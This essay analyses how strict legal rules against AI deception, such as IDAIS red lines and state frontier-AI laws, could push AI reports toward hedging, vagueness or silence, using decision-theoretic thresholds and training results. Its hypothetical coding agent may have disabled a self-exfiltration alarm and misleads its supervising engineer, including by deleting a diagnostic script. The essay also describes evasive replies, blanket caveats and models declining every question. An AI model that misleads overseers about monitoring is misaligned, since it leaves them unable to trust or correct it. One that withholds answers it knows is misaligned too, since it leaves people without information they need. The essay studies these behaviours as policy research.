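# How strict rules against AI deception could make AI reports hedged, vague or silent

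## What would a strict rule against AI deception forbid?

AI deception occurs when an AI system's output gives people false beliefs. Examples include a chatbot that writes fraudulent sales messages and an autonomous program that conceals its actions from the company running it. Since 2024, scientists, commentators and legislators have drafted rules against it. Some are "red lines", prohibitions that allow no exceptions, and others are ordinary statutes that carry fines.

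Several of the rules deal with deception of overseers, the people or bodies that rely on an AI system's reports to supervise it, such as its developer, an outside auditor, a regulator or a treaty inspector. A report is any statement by the system that an overseer uses to judge what the system did, knows or is likely to do. Overseers depend on reports because they can rarely check everything themselves. An AI system may change thousands of lines of code overnight, and asking it what it did takes far less time than reading the code.

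Suppose a strict rule against AI deception forbids every false or misleading output. A breach here means a violation that a court, regulator or other adjudicator finds. A developer could reduce breaches by making its system more accurate and candid, or by training it to weaken its claims, attach warnings to them or decline to answer. The second approach may cost less.

The example used throughout is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on its own, working on the internal software of the company that developed it. Overnight, the agent rewrites a module that handles network traffic. The same software contains a monitoring check that raises an alarm if any AI agent copies files, including those that make up the AI model itself, to a server outside the company. In the morning, the engineer who supervises the agent asks whether the change disabled the check. The agent has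 some evidence for either answer, and the engineer will rely largely on its reply to decide whether to inspect the code by hand.

### Three tests for a breach

A rule-maker has to decide what makes the agent's reply deceptive. There are three candidate tests, which often agree and sometimes do not.

The truth test compares the reply with the facts. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. Suppose the agent replies that the check still runs, but a setting in a file it had no permission to open has switched the check off. The reply fails the truth test, even though the agent had no evidence that the check was off.

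The honesty test compares a system's reply with what the system believes. Suppose an agent concludes from its evidence that its change disabled a check, but replies that the check still runs. If an engineer had repaired the check an hour earlier without the agent knowing, the reply would be true but would still fail the honesty test.

The effect test concerns what the recipient of a reply comes to believe. Suppose the agent deleted the one diagnostic script that would have exposed the fault, then replies that every diagnostic script in the project ran without errors. The sentence is true and the agent has no reason to doubt it, but the engineer wrongly concludes that the check works.

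Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) makes the effect test more precise. It counts a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. The engineer would stop believing that the check works after seeing the deleted script and having time to consider it, so the reply was deceptive by this test. Tarsney bases the test on the listener's own considered view rather than on what the evidence supports, for two reasons. An objective standard would require regulators to decide which beliefs are rational, and it would permit a system to mislead people for their own good, for instance by hiding a vaccine's side effects so that they rightly judge vaccines to be safe.

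Each test is hard to apply. For the truth test, an adjudicator must know the facts, and Evans and colleagues concede that often nobody does. They therefore target "suspected falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. For the honesty test, the adjudicator must know what a machine believes, and there is no agreed method for establishing this for every system. Evans and colleagues also identify a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for making a false statement and for stating only what it believes, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. The effect test doesn't require knowing what the machine believes, but the adjudicator must find out what listeners concluded and what they would have concluded with better information.

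### Strict liability and liability for fault

The tests determine what counts as a deceptive report. Whether a breach also requires fault is a separate choice. A driver who injures a pedestrian usually owes damages only if the driver was careless, but a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product however carefully it ran the factory, which is called strict liability. Fault ranges from intending a harm, to knowing of it without aiming at it, to causing it through carelessness, which lawyers call negligence.

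These standards treat the case of the locked file differently. A rule against intentional or knowing deception would not forbid the agent's reply, because the agent did not intend to mislead the engineer and did not know that the check was off. Under a negligence rule, the reply is a breach if a competent system would have noticed the file and asked for access, or at least mentioned it. Under a strict rule, the reply is a breach because any false or belief-distorting output is one, whatever the system's or developer's intent or care.

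Evans and colleagues propose a standard that forbids only negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. They would judge negligence by what information the system had, how well contemporary AI understands the topic, and how demanding the field's standards are. They think it unfair to penalise a system for a statement that all the available information supported. Motive would not matter, so a developer could not defend a negligent falsehood by showing that the system did not intend to deceive. They also suggest that in some settings a statement more likely true than false could still be unacceptable if its wording conveyed much more certainty than it deserved.

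The first argument for going further, to strict liability, is that a state of mind is hard to prove. On the traditional account that Tarsney describes, deceiving someone requires intending to produce a belief that one thinks is false. Whether present AI systems have intentions or beliefs is controversial, and even if everyone agreed that they did, it would be very hard to attribute a particular intention to a particular system. An operator whom a system persuades to connect it to other computers is in danger whatever the system intended or believed. Tarsney adds that AI systems can mislead on a scale no human liar could match. Evans and colleagues note that people may accept harsher penalties for AI falsehoods than for human ones, and that automated evaluation could make high standards cheaper to enforce. These arguments explain why a rule-maker might prefer to judge the output alone, but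 they don't show that care should count for nothing, since a negligence rule doesn't require intent either.

### Red lines and statutes

The best-known red line on deceiving overseers comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of AI scientists that began in 2023. Participants in the March 2024 meeting in Beijing signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Four are to copy or improve itself without human approval, to increase its power unduly, to help substantially in designing weapons of mass destruction, and to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth, headed "Deception", is to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able the system is to cross one of the other lines.

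This rule concerns a system's effect and does not mention intent or care. If the coding agent keeps reporting that the alarm for copied files works when it does not, its designers will misjudge whether it could copy itself unnoticed, and the agent breaks the rule even if the cause is innocent. The rule does not cover a single wrong reply, which is not consistent deception, or a false report about an unrelated bug, which has no bearing on the other four lines. The phrase "be able to" extends the rule to a system that could mislead its overseers but has not yet done so. The statement also makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross the lines, by means such as rigorous testing or mathematical proof.

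Red lines typically require proof of compliance before deployment. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, red lines on AI behaviour should do the same, because later fines cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. The article calls for definitions precise enough to test, with zones of clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour and a grey area between them that experts narrow over time. It concedes that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove compliance.

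The red-line texts of 2026 add little detail on deception. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a short "moral floor" for all countries that develop AI. One line reads, in full, "Do not deceive." Reif wants rules that ordinary people can remember, and argues that unclear ones become negotiable. But "deceive" is itself ambiguous. If it has its traditional sense, the line forbids only intentional deception, and an honest mistake does not break it. If it means "leave people with false beliefs", the line is the strictest wording of all, with no limit on subject, audience or frequency. The IDAIS scientists signed a newer declaration in London in 2026, which covers AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global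 AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began in September 2025, urges governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 but does not prescribe a text on deception.

California took a different approach in *Senate Bill 53* (2025), which regulates developers of "frontier models". It defines these models by the large amount of computing used to train them. Two of its provisions concern deception.

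One clause deals with models that deceive their developer. The statute's list of "critical safety incidents" includes a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must report the incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The deception itself is not an offence, but a large developer that fails to report it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The coding agent's mistake about the locked file would almost certainly fall outside the clause, because "to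 subvert" implies a purpose, though a deliberate cover-up might fall within it.

The other provision bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements to the public or the state about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own published safety frameworks. The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A sincere but careless statement is therefore still a breach, which makes the standard close to negligence. The coding agent's false assurance about the monitoring check could fall under this provision indirectly, because California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If a summary repeats the assurance, the developer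 has itself made a false statement, and its defence depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act moved towards the same standard. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 provided that developers shall not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents under the act, as the National Law Review reported. That wording forbade deliberate, materially misleading omissions but not honest mistakes, even careless ones. Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. It closely tracks the Californian law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the amended act's ban on false statements about safety frameworks has the same exception for good faith and reasonableness.

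Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law bans materially false or misleading statements (with a good-faith exception), requires incident reports within 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, repeats California's clause on deceptive techniques word for word. A separate Illinois bill would make it a violation to omit a material fact from a safety certification, one of the few wordings that directly cover silence.

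| Text | What it covers | Is an honest mistake a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Reif's "Do not deceive", Council on Foreign Relations (proposal) | Any deception by an AI system | Yes if "deceive" refers to effects, no if it requires intent |
| Beijing red line, IDAIS (proposal) | Systems able to mislead designers or regulators about specified dangers | Yes, if the misunderstanding is consistent |
| Statement ban, State of California (law) | Developers' false or misleading statements on catastrophic risk | Only if the statement was unreasonable |
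| Original RAISE Act, National Law Review (since amended) | Developers' false or misleading statements and omissions in required documents | No |
| Incident clause, State of California (law) | Models that deceive their developer to subvert monitoring; the duty is to report | Very probably not |

So far, only the proposals are strict. The three state laws apply to developers, and their bans on false statements excuse reasonable errors. A strict rule on what AI systems themselves tell their overseers would be new, so nobody can yet observe how developers respond to one.

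### Replies that commit to less

Asked about the monitoring check, the agent could reply with a plain yes or no. It could also give one of several replies that carry less risk of being false:

- "The check probably still runs, but I am not certain." This is a hedge, wording that weakens a claim's commitment.
- "The check still runs. AI systems make mistakes, so verify this independently." The second sentence is a blanket caveat if the agent attaches it to every report, however likely the report is to be wrong.
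- "The change affected some monitoring components." This is a vague statement if the agent could have named the component and its condition. The sentence fits a disabled check, a slower check and a check with a new file name.
- "I followed the project's guidelines on monitoring throughout the task." This is an evasion: it avoids committing to an answer without openly refusing to give one.
- "I cannot comment on the state of monitoring systems." This is a refusal. If the agent instead declines on the ground that it does not know, the refusal is an abstention.

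Some of these replies can be right, since an agent with mixed evidence should hedge and an agent with no evidence should abstain. The engineer loses useful information when the agent knew more than its reply conveyed, but the reply looks the same in both cases. "I am not certain" may accurately describe the evidence, or it may be a habit the agent learned because training rarely penalizes uncertain statements.

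### The system that states nothing

Evans and colleagues noticed the limiting case. They write truthfulness and honesty as conditions on every statement S that a system might make:

$$\text{Truthful} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. A system that states nothing meets both conditions, because it never states anything false or anything it doesn't believe. Similarly, a system is "undeluded" if it believes only what is true, so a system with no beliefs is undeluded. A coding agent that never answered a question would be perfectly truthful and honest by these definitions, but the engineer would learn nothing from it.

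The paper's remedy is to make the system's statements likely to be true and also make the system likely to state any truth it is asked about. The paper compares these goals to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound method proves only truths and a complete one can prove every truth. Penalizing false statements promotes soundness but not completeness.

The standard proposed in "Truthful AI" deliberately lets AI systems withhold information. The paper distinguishes narrow truthfulness, which is only the avoidance of falsehoods, from broad truthfulness, which includes being clear, informative, mostly cooperative and candid about the limits of one's knowledge. It favours broad truthfulness as a goal but considers it too vague to enforce, because developers could not tell what it required of them and adjudicators could not apply it consistently. The narrow standard should almost never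 require a system to divulge particular information, "always offering the option of staying silent". The paper allows that later standards might require more.

A partial safeguard called truthfulness amplification lets a user who suspects a misleading reply ask the system a further question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the reply misleading. The engineer could ask the agent this about its diagnostic scripts. Tarsney objects that many people who receive AI-written messages have no chance to ask anything, and that a capable system might steer users away from the right questions or answer them misleadingly without saying anything false. The safeguard also fails if the agent stays silent, since an agent that may decline the original question may decline the follow-up as well.

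A system that reports next to nothing deceives nobody, and a strict rule might give developers a reason to build one. The fine falls on the developer, who decides in training which replies to reward. Under a strict rule, no amount of care fully protects a definite answer, because even a careful system will sometimes be wrong, whereas a refusal cannot be false. The red-line demand for proof before deployment adds to the pressure, because it is easier to prove that a system makes few claims than that all its claims are true. But developers also have reasons to build systems that answer. Customers pay for agents that answer questions, an engineer who gets no answer can inspect the code or switch the agent off, and a rule against omissions could make silence a breach too. Whether a strict rule would push developers towards near-silent systems depends on how large the penalty is compared with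 the value of a correct answer, and on whether adjudicators treat a vague reply as a breach in itself.

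## When does a penalty for falsehood make silence the better choice?

The answer depends on how likely a claim is to be right, and on how much a false claim costs compared with what a true one earns. Suppose that training gives the coding agent 1 point for a correct claim and 0 points for silence, and takes away λ (lambda) points for a false claim. Lambda is the error penalty, the cost of a false statement measured in units of the gain from a correct one. If the agent has a probability p of being right, a claim earns on average

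$$p - (1-p)\lambda$$

Silence earns 0, so a claim pays only if this quantity is above 0. Gathering the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, and therefore

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which making a claim scores better on average than staying silent. When the penalty for a false claim equals the reward for a correct one, λ is 1 and the agent should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%, and a penalty of 49 raises it to 98%. No finite penalty raises it to 100%, but a red line that covers every false statement amounts to an infinite penalty, and an agent that obeyed it would state only what is certain.

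With no penalty, the threshold is zero and a guess never scores worse than silence. Most tests of AI systems work this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the same paper, that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing. A system therefore gains nothing by admitting ignorance unless there is some penalty for falsehood, and the difficulty is deciding how large it should be.

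### Chow's rule

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems, which assign an input such as a scanned character to a category. Chow allowed these systems to "reject" an input, meaning to decline to classify it, and derived the best rule for doing so: reject when the most probable category is not probable enough. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, give the cut-off in terms of three costs, those of a correct answer, a rejection and an error:

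$$\frac{w_{\text{reject}} - w_{\text{correct}}}{w_{\text{error}} - w_{\text{correct}}}$$

In the agent's case the costs are −1, 0 and λ, so the ratio is 1/(1+λ). This is the largest chance of error at which answering is no worse than silence, and subtracting it from 1 gives the confidence threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2. The system should then answer only above 80% confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of 4 on the scale used here. According to the paper, the system does not need to know its exact probability, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The person who receives the answer learns only that the system's confidence was above the threshold.

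Chow also described the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies Chow's analysis to quantum measurement, notes that rejecting more cases reduces errors with diminishing returns. A system that rejects its most doubtful cases first removes many errors with few rejections. The remaining answers are mostly correct, so further rejections remove fewer errors and more correct answers.

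### One hundred reports

Suppose the coding agent could make 100 reports to the engineer, 40 with 99% confidence, 30 with 95%, 20 with 85% and 10 with 60%. Suppose too that its confidence is well calibrated, meaning it matches how often the agent is right. If the agent made all 100 reports, on average 91.1 would be true and 8.9 false. The table gives the expected results for an agent that applies the threshold exactly.

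| Error penalty | Confidence threshold | Reports stated | False reports stated | True reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 70 | 1.9 | 23 |
| 49 | 98% | 40 | 0.4 | 51.5 |
| 199 | 99.5% | 0 | 0 | 91.1 |

The agent's coverage is the share of questions to which it gives a definite answer, which here is the number of reports stated out of 100. Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 removes 7 falsehoods and 23 truths, or about 3 truths for each falsehood. Raising it from 9 to 49 removes 19 truths for each falsehood, and raising it from 49 to 199 removes 99. At the highest penalty the agent makes no false statements, but the engineer learns nothing about any of the 100 matters, including the 40 on which the agent was almost certain.

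The numbers in the table are invented, and a different spread of confidence levels would change the results. An agent that was 99.9% confident in every report would still make them all at a penalty of 199. A heavy penalty is therefore harmless where the system is nearly always right and knows it. It suppresses the most reports on hard questions with mixed evidence, such as whether a change to one module has disabled a check in another.

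### Adjudicators who make mistakes

So far only false statements bring a penalty. In practice a court, regulator or automated grader will sometimes condemn a true one, perhaps because it misread the code or because it thought the wording misleading. Suppose the adjudicator wrongly condemns a share e of true statements. A condemned statement still has its value of 1, because the engineer still learns something true, but it also costs λ. The average earnings from a claim become p(1 − eλ) − (1 − p)λ, and the threshold rises to

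$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda-\lambda e}$$

With a penalty of 9 and an adjudicator that makes no mistakes, the threshold for reporting is 90% confidence. If the adjudicator wrongly penalizes 5% of true statements, the threshold rises to about 94%, and the agent still makes the reports it is 95% confident in. At 6%, the threshold passes 95%, and the agent withholds those 30 reports.

If the adjudicator wrongly condemns a fraction e of true statements and the penalty is λ, an agent that states a truth it is certain of earns 1 − eλ on average. This is negative when e exceeds 1/λ, so the agent does better to stay silent. At a penalty of 9, the agent withholds even certain truths if the adjudicator wrongly condemns more than about 11% of true statements. The limit falls to about 2% at a penalty of 49 and 0.5% at 199. Heavy penalties therefore require very accurate adjudicators, and accuracy is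 hardest to achieve under the effect test.

The opposite mistake, missing falsehoods, lowers the threshold for answering. If the adjudicator catches only a third of false statements, a penalty of 9 works like a penalty of 3, and the agent answers above 75% confidence. Tripling the penalty to 27 restores the 90% threshold as long as the adjudicator never condemns a truth. But the larger penalty also applies to wrongly condemned truths, so even an agent certain of a truth does better to stay silent once the adjudicator condemns more than about 4% of truths, down from about 11% with a penalty of 9.

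### Caveats and penalties for silence

The agent can also keep its claim and add a warning. Suppose that a caveat lowers the penalty for a false claim from λ to λ′, because an adjudicator treats a qualified error more leniently, and that the caveat itself costs c, for instance because it makes the report less useful to the engineer. A plain claim earns p − (1 − p)λ and a claim with a caveat earns p − c − (1 − p)λ′. The caveat pays when

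$$(\lambda-\lambda')(1-p) > c$$

The left side is the expected reduction in the penalty, which grows with the chance of being wrong. If adding a caveat loses the agent points, the agent therefore adds one only to claims it is less sure of. Suppose a caveat reduces the penalty for a false report from 49 points to 4, but adding it loses the agent half a point. The agent makes its 99% reports plainly, since a caveat would reduce the expected penalty by only 0.45 points, and adds the caveat to its 95% reports. It still withholds the reports held at 85% and 60%. The engineer receives 70 reports in two groups, and the caveat correctly marks the less reliable group.

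If the agent loses nothing by adding the caveat, the condition for adding it holds for every claim that is less than certain. The agent then attaches it to everything it states as a blanket caveat, and the engineer can no longer use it to tell a 99% report from an 85% one. The caveat still protects the developer, and coverage recovers because the agent now does better by making 90 of the 100 reports than by withholding them. Whether warnings follow this pattern outside the model depends on how courts treat them and on what people lose by issuing them.

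A rule-maker might instead penalize silence. If silence costs o points, a claim has to beat −o rather than 0, and the threshold falls to

$$p > \frac{\lambda-o}{1+\lambda}$$

When the penalty for a falsehood is 49 points, deducting 2 points for silence lowers the confidence threshold for reporting from 98% to 94%, so the agent again makes the 30 reports it holds with 95% confidence. Deducting 20 points lowers the threshold to 58%, and the agent then makes all 100 reports, including the 8.9 expected to be false. If the penalty for silence equals the penalty for a falsehood, the threshold is zero and the agent should always guess. An agent that stays silent because it has no evidence also loses points, unless the adjudicator can tell that it isn't withholding something.

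### Over-deterrence in law and economics

Economists who study law reason similarly about accidents. Over-deterrence occurs when a penalty is so heavy or uncertain that it also discourages conduct the rule-maker wants. These economists don't automatically consider a reduction in the activity that causes harm to be a defect.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates how carefully people act from how much they act. Careful drivers still hit pedestrians, but under a negligence rule a driver who takes due care pays nothing, and so ignores the risk of each additional trip and drives too much. Under strict liability the driver pays for every accident, and so drives carefully and makes only trips worth more than the expected harm. Shavell proves that strict liability leads to the best outcome in this setting, where the victim's behaviour does not affect the risk.

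Making a report is like taking a trip in Shavell's argument. Under a negligence rule, a careful agent is not penalized for its remaining errors, so it has no reason to withhold a doubtful claim. Under a strict rule, it drops claims whose expected penalty outweighs their benefit, as his argument recommends. Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticizes courts for limiting strict liability to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues that danger should suffice. A supporter of strict rules could likewise argue that false assurances about dangerous AI systems should be strictly penalized, however common they are.

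Shavell's conclusion, however, holds only if the penalty equals the actual harm and the person who pays it also receives the benefits of the activity. The driver, who enjoys the trip, meets the second condition. A developer meets it when its own engineer uses the agent's report, but largely fails to when the report goes to a regulator or treaty inspector, who gains most of the benefit and usually pays nothing for it. Suppose a false report does 9 units of harm and a true one is worth 9 units, of which the developer receives 1. A fine equal to the harm sets λ at 9 and the threshold at 90%, yet a report does more good than harm on average whenever it is more likely true than false. In the example of 100 reports, the agent withholds 30, of which 23 are true and 7 false, and society loses a net 144 units. To correct this, a rule-maker would have to set the fine below the harm or pay the developer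 for true reports.

Raising the penalty also encourages the agent to check its claims up to a point, and then discourages it. Suppose the agent is 85% confident in a claim and can raise its confidence to 99% by triggering a test alarm before it replies. With a penalty of 1, the test adds 0.28 points to the agent's average score. With a penalty of 9 it adds 0.90, because without the test the agent would do best to stay silent. With a penalty of 49 it adds 0.50, and with a penalty of 199 it adds nothing, since even the tested claim is too risky to make.

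Shavell also explains that courts seldom include how much people do something in the standard of care, because a judge would then have to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive. A rule against unjustified silence would require a similar judgment about how much an AI system ought to report. Where both sides can reduce the risk, as an engineer can by reading the code, Shavell proves that no liability rule leads both to act efficiently, because that would require each to bear the whole loss.

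### Uncertain standards

Drivers in Shavell's model know what the law requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper behind their 1986 article on the same subject, consider people who do not. Their defendant chooses a level of conduct x, where higher values benefit the defendant by B(x) and impose expected costs of L(x) on others. F(x) is the probability that a court will find that level unlawful, in which case the defendant pays L(x). The defendant's expected gain is

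$$B(x) - F(x)L(x)$$

At the socially best level x*, where an increase in x would add as much to B as to L, the slope of this expression is

$$[1-F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) - F'(x^*)\,L(x^*)$$

If the slope is positive, the defendant goes too far, and if it is negative, the defendant is too cautious. The left term reflects the chance of escaping punishment, which weakens the incentive to hold back. The right term reflects a gain from caution, because a small step back lowers the chance of having to pay for all the harm. If the agent's conduct is how boldly it words its claims, replacing "the check runs" with "the check probably runs" reduces the risk of a full penalty, even where the bolder wording would have been more useful to the engineer.

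Calfee and Craswell show that excess caution can arise even when courts err equally often in both directions. This excess disappears if violators pay only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, because a slight violation then costs very little. A fixed fine, by contrast, is as large for a barely misleading statement as for an outrageous one. They also reject the standard advice to multiply penalties by one over the probability of punishment. In their model, that advice is right only in special cases, and the multiplier should be less than one where defendants are already too cautious.

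Other economists consider the effect on behaviour minor. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that greater uncertainty leads a rational company to adjust its compliance effort only slightly, while the higher chance of punishment directly reduces its profits. They cite this as a reason why large corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. Their argument fits choices that vary smoothly, such as how much to spend on testing, but the choice between answering and staying silent is all-or-nothing. In the example above, a rise in wrongful findings from 5% to 6% removed 30 reports at once, because a small loss was enough to make speaking worse than silence, which carried no risk.

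In American free-speech law, the corresponding idea is the chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful speech because they fear that a court might punish it. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, traces it to the uncertainty of the legal process. Because courts make mistakes and the US Constitution gives speech special weight, Schauer argues that rules should lean towards protecting speech, even if some harmful speech goes unpunished. American defamation law does this by requiring public officials who sue to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth.

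This argument applies only partly to AI reports. Schauer's conclusion depends on the view that wrongly punishing speech is worse than wrongly tolerating it. AI reports matter here because overseers learn from them, and a false assurance can be worse than no answer. The engineer can inspect the code if the agent says nothing about the copying alarm, but probably won't if the agent wrongly says that the alarm works.

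### From a fine to a training signal

The calculations assume the agent pays the penalty, but the developer pays it, and it affects the agent only through training.

The developer first has to convert the law into a value of λ. Suppose a correct answer earns the developer one cent and a breach carries a fine of $1 million. If one false statement in 10 million leads to a fine, the expected cost of a falsehood is 10 cents and λ is 10, which gives a threshold of about 91%. If one in a billion does, the expected cost is a tenth of a cent and the threshold is about 9%. The same law could therefore lead to near-silence or almost unrestricted guessing, depending on how often regulators detect breaches. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says penalties based on real-world harm are impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. It recommends stating the threshold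 in each question instead, as some human exams that deduct marks for wrong answers effectively do. A law with uncertain enforcement doesn't specify a threshold.

Telling a model about the penalty may not be enough to make it abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and allowed them to abstain on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and answered about as often at a penalty of 100 as at a penalty of 1. These models, which included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than those now in use, but the result suggests that a penalty has to be part of the training reward to have much effect.

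Once a penalty for falsehood makes silence the better choice, the silence can spread beyond the reports that the law covers. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), most existing training methods use a fixed error penalty, so the model cannot adapt to different confidence requirements. If a developer trained its agent this way to satisfy a rule about safety reports, the agent might also become reticent about ordinary bugs. The paper presents a method that lets one model follow whatever confidence threshold the user states, so a developer could confine the caution to regulated reports.

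A developer can also make a model withhold answers without penalizing errors. If training gives r points for a correct answer, b for "I don't know" and nothing for an error, answering has the higher expected reward only when p, the probability of being correct, exceeds b/r. Subtracting b from every reward turns this into a penalty for errors, with λ equal to b/(r − b). In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) use this form of Chow's rule to predict when training will teach a model to say "I don't know", and find that the outcome also depends on how fast the model's accuracy improves during training.

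The rule also assumes that the agent's estimates of its own chance of being right are accurate. Guan and colleagues point out that these probabilities can't be known exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. If the agent's "95%" reports are right only 85% of the time, at a penalty of 9 it will state them and lose half a point on each, on average. An underconfident agent will withhold reports it should make. A developer that is unsure of its agent's calibration, and fears fines more than it values extra answers, has a reason to set the threshold even higher.

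Finally, the formula applies to penalties on each false statement, but some rules, such as the Beijing red line, target patterns. If a rule allowed up to 5% of an agent's reports to be false, the agent in the example could state the 70 reports it held with at least 95% confidence and another 16 held with 85% confidence. On average, 4.3 of those 86 reports would be false, and the rule would give the agent no reason to withhold more. But the developer could also satisfy the rule by having the agent add trivially true statements. With 100 of these, the agent could state all 100 original reports and stay below the limit, with an average of 8.9 falsehoods in 200 statements.

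### When silence is what the rule-maker wanted

A high threshold can be justified. Suppose that a true reply about a module saves the engineer one hour of reading code, and a false reply leaves a fault that later takes up 49 hours. The penalty of 49 then matches the engineer's interests. An agent with a 98% threshold makes 40 reports and saves the engineer about 20 hours overall. An agent with a 90% threshold makes 70 reports, but its 1.9 falsehoods waste 93 hours and its truths save only 68. The engineer does better with the first agent, even though it leaves 60 modules to read by hand.

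The calculation works because the engineer can read the code. Overseers also ask about matters that are much harder to inspect, such as what an AI system has concluded about its own testing or how it would act in a situation that has not occurred. The overseer may have no other source on these matters, so silence can do harm that the engineer's example leaves out. The same formula that applies to a penalty for silence then gives a lower socially best threshold, so a single penalty for all reports cannot fit both kinds of question.

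If the agent can only make a flat claim or stay silent, the engineer also doesn't learn how confident it is. With that information, the engineer might accept 95% confidence for a module that formats log files but insist on inspecting one that affects the copying alarm. Under the honesty test, the sentence "I am 95% confident that the alarm works" is not deceptive if it matches what the agent believes, even if the alarm turns out to be off. Under a strict rule, an adjudicator might count the sentence as a breach whenever the alarm is off. At a penalty of 49, the agent would then do better to withhold that sentence too.

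## Do AI models trained under such penalties stop answering?

In experiments with small models, a moderate penalty for wrong answers mostly removed doubtful answers, while a heavy one could make a model decline every question, including those it had always answered correctly. Large commercial models have kept answering, but researchers have only told them about a penalty, not trained them under one.

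### Penalties from 0 to 20

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Mohamadi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to apply the scoring rule from the previous section, counting "I don't know" as silence. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. They used 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model has to work out which islanders are liars from what they say about each other. About a third of the puzzles are hard, with conditions nested inside other conditions.

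The copy trained with no penalty almost never said "I don't know", and about 15% of its answers were wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. Those copies declined 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones. A penalty of 10 brought wrong answers below 1%, and at 20 the model declined every puzzle.

The researchers then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table gives the results on 2,538 problems that they kept out of training.

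| Error penalty | Confidence threshold | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% |

The first point of penalty removed about 5 wrong answers and less than 1 correct answer in every 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 wrong answers but also 19 correct ones, or nearly 8 correct answers for each wrong one. The invented example of the coding agent's 100 reports showed the same pattern.

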